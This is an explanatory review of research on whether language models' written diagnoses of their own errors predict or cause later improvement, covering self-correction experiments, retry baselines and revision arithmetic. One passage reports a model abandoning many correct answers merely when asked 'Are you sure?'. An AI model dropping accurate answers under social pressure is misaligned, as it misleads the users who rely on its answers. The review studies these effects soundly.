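# Does a language model's stated diagnosis of its own errors predict any later change in its behavior?

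## What is a self-diagnosis, and how could it change what a model does later?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People use these models to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The models make mistakes and can write about them, often at length and apologetically, but it is not obvious that this writing is related to the mistakes they make later.

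Suppose a user asks a model to rename a function across a software project. The model changes the name in the main code but misses it in the test files, and the tests fail. When the user asks what went wrong, the model replies that it searched only the source folder and should have searched the whole project. This diagnosis is correct, and the model fixes the test files. The next day, in a new session, the user asks it to rename another function in the same project. Will it search the whole project this time?

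The model's reply is a self-diagnosis, meaning its own statement of what it did wrong and why. Whether a self-diagnosis is true is separate from its reflective fluency, which is how specific, articulate and self-critical it sounds, regardless of what happens later. A model might write several paragraphs regretting its haste and be wrong about the cause, or it might correctly say only "I searched the wrong folder." Correction means a measured change in later behavior that removes the diagnosed error. Repairing the test files fixes the first job, but someone has to check the second morning's search to see whether the habit has gone.

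How the model learned of its error also matters. In the example, it learned from failing tests, which are a form of external feedback, or information about an error that comes from outside the model. User complaints and reference answers are also external feedback. Intrinsic self-correction means revising an answer without any such information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term to distinguish this case from experiments that used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. In those experiments, an instruction to keep going revealed that the model's last answer was wrong.

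*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses "self-correction" more broadly, for any refinement of a response by a language model at the time of use, with or without outside help. It divides the usual procedure into an initial response, feedback on it and a refined response. Some methods skip the feedback, so a better second answer is not in itself evidence that the model diagnosed anything.

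### Four routes from a diagnosis to later behavior

What a trained model writes depends on the text in its input and on its weights, the numbers set during training. Most systems also choose each word at random, using probabilities that the model computes. A diagnosis can therefore change later behavior only if it becomes part of the input or affects the weights.

The shortest route runs through the rest of the same response. A model writes in small units called tokens and computes the probability of each one from all the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole text is a product:

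p_θ(x) = p_θ(x₁) · p_θ(x₂ | x₁) · … · p_θ(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the model writes halfway through an answer that it has been searching the wrong folder, those words become part of the input for every token that follows. They don't change earlier tokens, so an explanation written after an answer is finished leaves that answer as it was.

Later turns of the same conversation work in much the same way. The model keeps no record between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, describes the interface as stateless, so the developer's program normally sends the full history of the conversation with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same basic arrangement, along with features that store the history and supply it automatically. A diagnosis therefore reaches the next turn only if software includes it in the model's input. In the multi-step conversation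 illustrated in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the inputs and outputs carry over but the reasoning tokens do not, so a diagnosis that appears only in the reasoning may be gone by the next turn.

Text in a model's input can also make its later behavior worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely small models were to make a faulty call to a software tool before and after seeing that call fail. For a 360-million-parameter version of SmolLM2 working on code repairs, the probability of the failed call among the candidate actions rose from 0.089 to 0.856. Models of that size are much smaller than the ones people use for serious work, and they saw an error message rather than a diagnosis. But a diagnosis usually restates the mistake, which puts it in the input again.

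A diagnosis can carry over to a later session if a program saves it and adds it to that session's input. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through feedback in words, classifies such notes as experiential memory. Some systems store the raw reflection, while others condense a set of successes and failures into rules. The software has to retrieve the right note at the right moment, and a wrong note can carry its mistake into every session where it is used.

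Only training changes the model's weights. Tayal and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that writes a patch, runs the tests, criticizes its own work and revises. Its developers later train the model further on the successful and failed attempts, which affects all later use, including by people who never saw the diagnosis. A diagnosis can help produce the training data without appearing in it. Some methods train on the task, the critique and the revised answer together, but earlier ones dropped the critique and kept the revised answer. Training on preferences reduces a comparison between two responses to a single number.

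On the second morning in the example, it is possible that none of this has happened. The new session then starts with the same weights as the old one, and its input contains the new request but nothing from the previous day's conversation. The model computes the same probabilities as if it had never written the diagnosis. It may still search the whole project, because its choices are partly random, but the diagnosis cannot be the reason. It would be wrong to say that the model forgot its lesson, because the new session never had access to the diagnosis. For this reason, Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, declines to claim that models failed to learn from explanations in separate sessions. The user can supply the missing instruction by writing "search the tests as well" in the new request. The diagnosis will not necessarily reach the weights either. OpenAI, for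 example, does not train on data sent through its developer interface without the customer's explicit consent.

### Predicting a change and causing one

Even when a diagnosis has a way to affect a model's later behavior, predicting change is different from causing it. A diagnosis predicts change if models make fewer errors after better diagnoses, and it causes change if removing or altering the diagnosis changes the outcome.

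A good diagnosis can predict a correct second answer without helping to produce it. Suppose a model gets 100 problems wrong, 50 easy and 50 hard. It writes a good diagnosis for 40 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. Its second answer is right 80% of the time on the easy problems and 20% on the hard ones, whether or not the diagnosis is good.

| | Right second answers after a good diagnosis | Right second answers after a poor diagnosis |
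|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 |
| Hard problems | 2 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
| All problems | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

The bottom row alone shows that good diagnoses go with good second answers. A user who cannot tell the easy problems from the hard ones could even use this pattern to decide which answers to check. But if the model tries again without the diagnoses, it still gets 40 of the easy problems and 10 of the hard ones right, the same total of 50 as before. The easiness of a problem produced both the good diagnosis and the good second answer. (Clinical researchers face the same difficulty with patients' insight into their own problems, which might cause improvement or just accompany it.) Conversely, if all the diagnoses in a set are equally good, their quality cannot predict anything, yet deleting them might make the second answers worse.

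To test whether a diagnosis causes a later change in behavior, an experimenter has to remove or replace it. The retry baseline is the model's success rate when it tries again without writing a diagnosis, which shows how much a second attempt helps on its own. A sham diagnosis is a fluent diagnosis of a different error. If it helps as much as the real one, the improvement did not come from what the real diagnosis said. Neither test needs special access to the model. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages in a conversation need not have come from Claude, its model, so an experimenter can edit them and observe what the model does next.

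*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a self-correction system. In both, a model checks its answer, looks for the first faulty step, goes back to the point just before it and continues from there. One version discards what the model wrote about the error, and the other passes it on to the later stages. Passing it on nearly doubled the gain from self-correction for GPT-OSS, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI has published, while smaller models had difficulty using it. The written diagnosis therefore had an effect, but it also fed into the search for the faulty step, so part of the gain may come from going back to a better place. The comparison also doesn't show whether a sham diagnosis would have worked as well.

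### Detecting, locating, explaining and fixing

Correcting an error involves several tasks. In the renaming example, the model or its user has to detect that the work is wrong, locate the fault (an old name in a test file), explain it (the search was too narrow) and fix it. The evidence is mixed on whether each task depends on the one before it.

Models in 2023 seemed to struggle mainly with finding errors. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, gave models step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles and asked for the first wrong step. The best model, GPT-4, was right 52.87% of the time, though human annotators without special training almost always agreed with one another on these tasks. The researchers then gave Google's PaLM 2 the correct location of its errors and had it start again from there. On puzzles about tracking shuffled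 objects, this fixed 43.92% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.39% when the model restarted from a random step. Models have improved a great deal since, but the design is still good because the researchers supplied the location themselves and could measure how much it helped.

Samanta and colleagues report a result that looks similar but calls for more caution. Their models corrected an answer 2.7 times as often when they went back far enough to remove every faulty step. But the models themselves chose how far back to go, so the comparison has the same weakness as the invented table. The problems where a model easily finds its error may also be the ones it easily solves on a second try.

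A model can correct its answer even when its diagnosis of the error is missing or bad. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three models on school math problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, but it corrected 43 of the 148 when the prompt told it to check its work and fix any errors. GPT-3.5 recognized 137 of 168 but corrected only 45. Li suggests that some models correct errors by accident while solving the problem again, which seems the most likely explanation. When Li gave the models their own guesses about where the error was, corrections fell from 43 to 19 for Haiku and from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5, but rose from 5 to 8 of 30 for DeepSeek. These models are old and small, so the figures are no guide to current ones.

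*MemDoctor* (2026) found the same gap in agents that keep a memory of long dialogues. It examined 247 wrong answers whose source the experimenters knew, mostly because they had planted the errors. Without feedback, the model judged a third of these answers correct. After up to five rounds of being told only that its earlier answers were wrong, it had located 68% of the omissions but recovered from only 30% of them. It located fewer of the distortions (57%) but recovered from more (67%). Presumably, omissions are harder to recover from because the information is missing, while a distorted record may still contain enough of it to answer correctly.

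Sometimes a model fails to correct an error because of the content around it. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) used small Sudoku puzzles to test models that fill in the blanks of a text gradually instead of writing from left to right. A simple classifier could identify the wrong cells from the model's internal states, so those states contained information about the errors. But when the researchers blanked a wrong cell and left the rest of the grid unchanged, the model rarely filled in the right number.

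These experiments all scored whether a model located or repaired an error, but not whether it explained the error correctly. A model can correctly pick out step four as the faulty step without correctly identifying what is wrong with it.

The earliest technical use of "self-diagnosis" for language models was narrower still, and covered detection alone. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, showed a model a finished text and asked, for example, whether it contained a threat. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

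p(y | x) = p(Yes | q) / [p(Yes | q) + p(No | q)]

Here x is the text, y the unwanted trait, and q the text together with the question. On average, GPT2-XL's answers matched the labels of Perspective API, an automated scorer of toxic language, 72.7% of the time, and the largest T5 model's answers matched them 87.3% of the time. The smallest model did no better than chance.

Schick and colleagues change the model's output with a separate method that doesn't use this verdict, so the output would have been the same if they had never asked the yes-or-no question. The method runs the model a second time with a prompt announcing that the text to come contains the unwanted trait. It then lowers the probability, in the ordinary output, of words that the announcement makes more likely. If Δ is a word's ordinary probability minus its probability after the announcement, the method leaves the word's probability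 unchanged when Δ is zero or more, and otherwise multiplies it by e^(λΔ), where λ sets the strength. It then rescales the probabilities. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average rate of unwanted traits in GPT2-XL's output fell from 39.4% to 28.8% with λ at 10 and to 17.6% with λ at 100, though at 100 the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

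## When a model critiques its own answer, is the next answer better?

Two papers from the spring of 2023 suggested that models could improve their answers just by criticizing and revising them. Madaan and colleagues reported that a method called Self-Refine improved results in math, coding and dialogue. Kim and colleagues reported that a similar method, RCI, raised scores by about 7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and by about 15% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

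### Where the early gains came from

Later that year Huang and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the use of correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which RCI and other methods relied on. This protected right answers from further change, and on multiple-choice questions it also let the model rule out the option it had just picked. Under these conditions GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, GPT-3.5 scored 75.1% on GSM8K and only 38.1% on CommonSenseQA after one round of review. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K after two rounds. The other two models they tested also ended below their first scores on both tests.

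The drop on CommonSenseQA is so large that the request to review the answer probably caused it. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options on that test often look relevant to the question, so the request can push a model toward one of them.

Huang and colleagues found two other problems with the earlier comparisons. First, reviewing an answer takes several calls to the model, and a fair comparison would give a simpler method the same number of calls. With nine responses per question, a popular method in which several copies of a model debate their answers scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. Second, the first prompt sometimes described the task less fully than the later request for feedback did. This was true of a constrained writing task on which Self-Refine's published score rose from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues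 put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which covers work up to May 2024, similarly found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks using feedback they were prompted to write. Exceptions included questions with several answers that a model can check one at a time. Correction also worked with reliable external feedback or when developers had trained a model for it on a large scale. The survey calls a comparison unfair if the second answer gets help that the first could have had, for example when a system searches the web only while revising.

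### The arithmetic of a second pass

A review can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones. If the repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the spoiling rate is the share of right answers that become wrong, then:

second accuracy − first accuracy = (share wrong × repair rate) − (share right × spoiling rate)

Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right at first, repairs 30% of the wrong ones and spoils 8% of the right ones. It gains 20% × 30% = 6.0 points and loses 80% × 8% = 6.4 points, so its accuracy falls by 0.4 points. The repair rate is almost four times the spoiling rate, but there are four times as many right answers to spoil. With the same two rates, the result depends heavily on where the model starts:

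| Right at first | Points repaired | Points spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18.0 | 3.2 | +14.8 |
| 60% | 12.0 | 4.8 | +7.2 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 6.4 | −0.4 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 7.6 | −6.1 |

Real models show the same pattern. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applied this accounting to 29 models with publicly available weights. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right ones to wrong. Its accuracy still fell by about one percentage point, because 89% of its first answers were right. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

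The largest gain Zhang reports on GSM8K was for Llama-3.1-8B, which went from 17.4% to 43.0% even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. The first score is suspiciously low for grade-school math, so the second pass may mostly have made up for a poor first attempt, as in the Self-Refine writing task. Zhang also tested the wording of the request by giving 11 models the same first answers on BoolQ with five different instructions for reviewing them. All five lowered average accuracy. The most neutral one did the least damage, and stronger encouragement to switch made more right answers wrong than it corrected.

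### Do stronger models repair less?

The table uses the same repair rate at every level of accuracy, which may overstate the share of errors that strong models repair. Of the three models that Li tested on school math, DeepSeek was the most accurate, at 94.0%, but it repaired only 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and repaired 26.8% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku got 70.4% right and repaired 29.1%. Li attributes this to strong models making fewer but "deeper" errors. A model can easily catch an arithmetic slip on a second look, but if it misread the problem, it tends to misread it again. Consistent with this, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, while 77% of DeepSeek's came from faulty logic or from setting up the problem wrongly.

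This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its true repair rate could be from about 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two rates. The models also labeled their own errors. And a strong model's remaining errors are mostly on hard problems, where any type of error would be hard to fix on a second attempt.

Li tested review only on wrong answers, so we don't know how often it would have made right answers wrong, but even a low rate could cancel a strong model's gain. On 500 problems, fixing wrong answers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 9 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 1. DeepSeek would have lost that gain if review had made five of its 470 right answers wrong.

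### People and models under the same rules

Second looks may not be very useful for either people or models. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested this by putting both through the same procedure. In the first pass, a person or model answered a question. In the second, they saw only the question and an earlier answer, and decided whether to keep or change that answer. The people were crowdworkers with at least a high-school education, and the researchers aimed for five per item.

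The first of three tasks was to guess the 1-to-10 rating that went with each of 908 movie reviews. The second, MalAlgoQA, had 709 math questions, each with a chosen answer that might be wrong, and the task was to pick which of four explanations led to that answer. The third, TISER, was to answer 250 questions about the order and timing of events. The table gives the results before and after revision. The movie column shows the average squared error, so lower is better.

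| | Movie ratings (error) | MalAlgoQA (% right) | TISER (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.764 → 1.855 | 75.0 → 74.3 | 45.6 → 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2.011 → 2.242 | 77.6 → 77.5 | 49.2 → 48.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.594 → 2.058 | 82.9 → 81.5 | 53.6 → 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.760 → 2.021 | 80.1 → 78.7 | 52.8 → 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 94.8 → 95.3 | 53.6 → 52.0 |
| People (average) | 2.431 → 1.997 | 83.0 → 88.0 | 38.2 → 40.0 |

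People improved on all three tasks. The models got worse at rating movies and barely changed on the other two. On those two tasks they did about as well when they answered afresh without seeing their first answer. Claude was an exception in both directions, since seeing its first answer cost it 2.0 points on MalAlgoQA and gained it 1.8 on TISER. (The paper's text says that no model gained significantly, but its own table marks this gain as significant.)

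Part of the loss on movie ratings came from the prompt, which attributed the earlier answer to "another annotator", even when the model had written it, and had the model agree or disagree with it. When Tao and colleagues asked for a change only if the model found a specific error, the model revised much less often and the loss shrank but didn't disappear.

The models showed some ability to detect their errors. On MalAlgoQA they changed wrong answers at 3 to 21 times the rate of right ones, though on movie ratings the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. Ratios of 3 or more still produced no gain in accuracy, which the arithmetic above explains. If 80% of answers are right, a model that changes wrong answers at four times the rate of right ones will change equal numbers of each. Every right answer it changes becomes wrong, but only some of the wrong answers it changes become right. If a third of them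 do, with 80% of answers right at the start, the ratio has to exceed 12 before accuracy rises.

Tao and colleagues then told the models whether their first answer to each MalAlgoQA question was right, without revealing the correct one. A model that drops its wrong answer and picks at random from the other three will be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 37.2%. GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, no better than chance, and Mistral and Llama only about 17%, which is worse than chance. All five models did 1.1 to 7.4 points better than they had without the hint, but much of this gain came from leaving right answers alone, which they did at least 97% of the time.

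Revision doesn't seem to fail mainly because the first answer is poor. When people revised models' answers, they rarely made them worse overall, even where the models' first answers had been better than their own. When models revised one another's movie ratings, they nearly always made them worse overall. Models did improve people's movie ratings, but those had larger errors to begin with.

Four of the main models in this July 2026 paper date from 2024, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025. An appendix tests two newer models, on MalAlgoQA only and over five runs. Both did slightly worse after a second pass. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.78% to 96.36%, though it could have gained at most about 3 points, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.21% to 83.14%. These results suggest that newer models don't automatically benefit from a second pass, but they are weak evidence about harder or more open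 tasks.

The multiple-choice format may also matter. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested six mostly small models on the same questions with and without answer options. The models rarely changed their answers, right or wrong, when they had options. Without options, they corrected many wrong answers in the first round or two, but then increasingly changed right answers to wrong ones.

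### Can a second look reduce uncertainty?

Tao and colleagues offer a general explanation: without outside information, revising an answer cannot reduce uncertainty about the correct one. If this were a law, intrinsic self-correction could never work, so it is worth spelling out. Let X be the question, Y the correct answer and A the model's first answer. The model produces A from X using its fixed weights and some random choices, so for anyone who already has X, A adds no information about Y:

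H(Y | X, A) = H(Y | X)

Here H is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The equation is true, but it doesn't imply that revision is useless. In a math problem the question determines the answer, so H(Y | X) is zero before the model writes anything. The model can still be wrong because it hasn't worked the answer out. For example, the prime factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97. Few people can see that at a glance, but they can work it out with a few minutes of division, without outside help.

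*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers a definition of information that fits this case. Its measure depends on what an observer with limited computing power can extract from the data, so computation can create information. The measure Tao and colleagues use isn't bound by the equation either. It compares how often a model answers correctly before and after revision, over ten runs, on a logarithmic scale. A model that goes from four correct answers in ten to eight gains one bit, and better reasoning alone can produce that gain.

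The crowdworkers also improved without outside information, which is further evidence against the general claim. The claim is more convincing for movie ratings, since a review doesn't fully determine the number its writer chose. Rereading the review can't supply what it leaves out, although it can help someone who misread it.

A better test is a task where the question fixes what counts as a right answer and the model can check its work. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses SAT, in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula comes out true. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Without any feedback, a second pass raised accuracy from 75.64% to 93.59% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 78.63% to 92.74% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Claude Haiku changed none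 of its right answers to wrong ones, and no model did so on more than 2.1% of the whole set.

Stav and colleagues did not compare this method with a fresh attempt that used the same amount of computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation alone. Even so, the gain refutes the general claim, since extra computation is not outside information. The results also don't fit Li's pattern. On SAT, the weakest model repaired about half of its errors and the strongest repaired all of them (calculated from the paper's counts). Strong models may have trouble repairing their errors mainly when they can't easily check the answer.

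The same models did less well on other tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 35.0% to 34.5% on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, and changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0% on expert-level multiple-choice questions, but changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones. This pattern looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes.

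### Results with newer models

Scores also change little when models revise longer written answers. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law, math and the humanities, and counted an answer as right only if it met every item on a checklist. Over five turns of unguided revision, scores changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18.7% to 20.8%. When told which items it had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%.

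Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it saw the checklist without learning which items it had failed, compared with 31.3% when it revised unaided. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can fix faults but struggle to identify them. This is probably partly right, but the researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so a checklist can also give the model outside information about what a good answer should contain.

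Even a short request to reconsider can affect models very differently. *Certainty robustness* (2026) asked models "Are you sure?" after each of 200 questions. Gemini 3 Pro went from 169 right answers to 174, correcting seven wrong answers and changing two right ones to wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected ten and changed nine to wrong. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 right answers to 67, apparently because it treated the question as a sign that it had been wrong.

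Asking a model to reconsider its answers is more likely to help if it revisits only the doubtful ones, because fewer right answers are then at risk. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tested this on images and data from astronomical surveys, asking models to reconsider cases where they had expressed low confidence. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected a significant number of its errors and changed no right answers to wrong ones. GPT-5.4, with a high reasoning setting, gained 8.57 points, but it changed 18.75% of its right answers to wrong ones, and the gain could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 29 wrong answers in its 35 cases, but it corrected none of them and made no right answers wrong. The samples are small, but Claude Opus 4.7's result is a real gain by a fairly recent model without outside feedback.

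The most impressive gains come from systems that review a proof many times. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), a model wrote a solution, improved it, listed its errors and revised it. The system accepted a solution only after it had passed five checks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 doing every step, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models scored 21% to 38% when they wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best one.

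It is hard to tell how much of this came from the criticism. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly, and they note that Gemini almost always used up its reasoning allowance on the first attempt, so the next step gave it more room to finish. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared self-critique with repeated sampling using the same number of tokens, and found that self-critique never reliably did better in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

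Training can make a model's reviews of its own work more useful. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that their proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws. They then trained it to write a proof and then assess it. About three-quarters of the reward depended on the proof, and the rest on whether the assessment gave an accurate score and described real problems. After training, the model revised its proofs using its own assessments, and their average quality rose substantially over up to seven rounds. It had no outside feedback during those rounds, though its training had relied on a checking model that learned from proofs scored by human experts.

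## Does the content of the diagnosis matter, or only the second attempt?

Many experiments on reflection let the model retry only the questions it got wrong. Its correct answers still count, so its score cannot fall.

A program that guesses at random on a test with four options per question gets 25% right on average. If it guesses again on the questions it missed, it gets a quarter of those right too, and its score rises to 43.75%. Printing a self-criticism between the two guesses would not change this result.

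Real models gain in a similar way because their answers vary. A model that gets a question right seven times in ten will sometimes get it wrong, and its next attempt will probably succeed whatever it writes in between. The retry baseline measures this gain, so a diagnosis deserves credit only if it improves results beyond that baseline. Someone also has to tell the model which answers were wrong, so these experiments don't test intrinsic self-correction.

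### Writing trick questions twice

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. People tend to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The new questions had to be clear and simple, and they could not copy any published test item. In half of the 64 sessions the models invented four questions, and in the other half they looked for four existing trick questions from outside the test. Three models judged each question, and it failed if any of them found a fault.

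The model then reflected on its failures and wrote an explanation, a list of keywords and a set of instructions. It tried again using each of these, and once more with no written diagnosis. On average, the share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

A second attempt would produce most of that gain anyway. If it had the same 23% chance of success as the first, the score would reach 23% + (77% × 23%), or about 41%. The same rough calculation predicts 31% for invented questions, slightly above the actual score of 28%. For existing questions it predicts 49%, but the actual score was 60%, perhaps because ruling out the first choice narrows the search. The judges' mistakes may also have raised the scores. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human graders, and when a judge wrongly rejects a good question, the model gets another chance at something it had done correctly.

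The plain retry is the more direct comparison. The repair rates below are approximate and come from the paper's counts of failed items.

| What the model had for its second attempt | Failed items repaired | Same kind of fault, when the attempt failed again |
|---|---|---|
| No written diagnosis | 27% | 88.8% |
| Keywords | 26% | 83.6% |
| Instructions | 24% | 84.7% |
| Explanation | 35% | 84.4% |

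Weatherhead and colleagues found that keywords and instructions did no better than simply trying again. The explanation may have helped a little. It did better than all three when they pooled the results from all eight models, but its lead was not significant within six of those models.

After 97 of the 120 first failures that the researchers sorted by type (81%), the same kind of fault recurred. For example, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly wrote that it was not part of the test. On the second attempt, it justified the same choice and submitted the riddle again. It mentioned the rule against copying items from the test in its reasoning but didn't apply it correctly.

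The 81% is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because most failures were of a few common kinds. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that if the models' failures came at random from the observed mix, a second failure would match the first 74.7% of the time. The actual rate among second attempts that failed was 85.4%, so the models repeated their own faults only about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

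### Reflections written with the answer in view

The procedure came from *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (Renze and Guven, 2024), which had found much larger differences between kinds of reflection. Renze and Guven gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and math. The models retried only the questions they had missed, either knowing only that they had been wrong or with one of several kinds of written reflection. The table shows the percentage of all questions that four of the models had right after the retry.

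| | First attempt | Plain retry | General advice | Explanation of the error | Worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 87.6 | 92.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.2 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 93.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.1 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 81.2 | 81.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37.6 | 48.1 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 60.0 |

GPT-4 corrected 41 of its 214 wrong answers (19%) on a plain retry, about the rate expected from random guessing among four or five options. It corrected 90 (42%) with an explanation and 139 (65%) with a worked solution. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the content made almost no difference.

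This is weaker evidence that explanations help most models than it first appears, because the models wrote their reflections after seeing the correct answer. A program then blanked out the letter and text of that answer but left most of the reasoning that led to it. A worked solution with only its last line missing is a very strong hint. An explanation of the error can also reveal much of the solution, since "I should have divided by the total" practically solves some problems. Renze and Guven acknowledge that hints got through. Their results show that information about the right answer helps, but a model that doesn't know the answer can't put such information into its diagnosis.

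The reported significance levels don't help much in answering this question either. Renze and Guven found that every kind of reflection beat the first attempt with p < 0.001. Their test compares the number of answers that improved with the number that got worse, but the models retried only wrong answers, so none could get worse. Thirteen newly correct answers out of 1,000 would have been enough to reach that level. They did not report a test comparing explanations with the plain retry, which would have been more useful.

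Giving both groups the same information can limit this problem. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) runs five coding agents with and without a diagnosis that a separate tool derives from software tests. Some of the agents already use such tests without the diagnosis, so for those agents, access to the tests alone can't explain any advantage from the diagnosis.

### Removing the critique or changing its detail

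In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of whether critiques are necessary. They had models either criticize their own harmful responses before revising them or revise them directly, then scored the results with a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Critiquing first made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. The researchers kept the critique step anyway, partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

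Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, varied the amount of detail in critiques that were always correct. They tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph coloring (coloring points so that no two connected points match), Blocksworld (planning how to stack blocks) and Mystery Blocksworld (the same task with the names disguised). A program checked each answer and, if it was wrong, reported only that it was wrong, the first error or all the errors. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to find a solution and could see its earlier attempts. For comparison, the researchers also repeated the original question, with no history or critique, until the checker accepted an answer.

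| Problems solved out of 100 | One attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

On three of the four tasks, adding detail to the critique had no detectable effect, and 25 fresh attempts solved more problems than any form of critique. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from making enough guesses and having a reliable checker. That conclusion fits those three tasks but not Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score from 60 to 87. With 100 problems, that gap is too large to be chance. The Blocksworld critique identifies an action that can't be carried out and explains why, which is useful for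 repairing a plan. The same kind of critique didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, possibly because GPT-4 could make little sense of the disguised names.

When GPT-4 wrote the critiques itself and decided when to stop, its score rose to 55 in Blocksworld but fell from 16 to 2 in graph coloring. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings in a separate test, so it probably discarded many correct answers in the graph coloring run.

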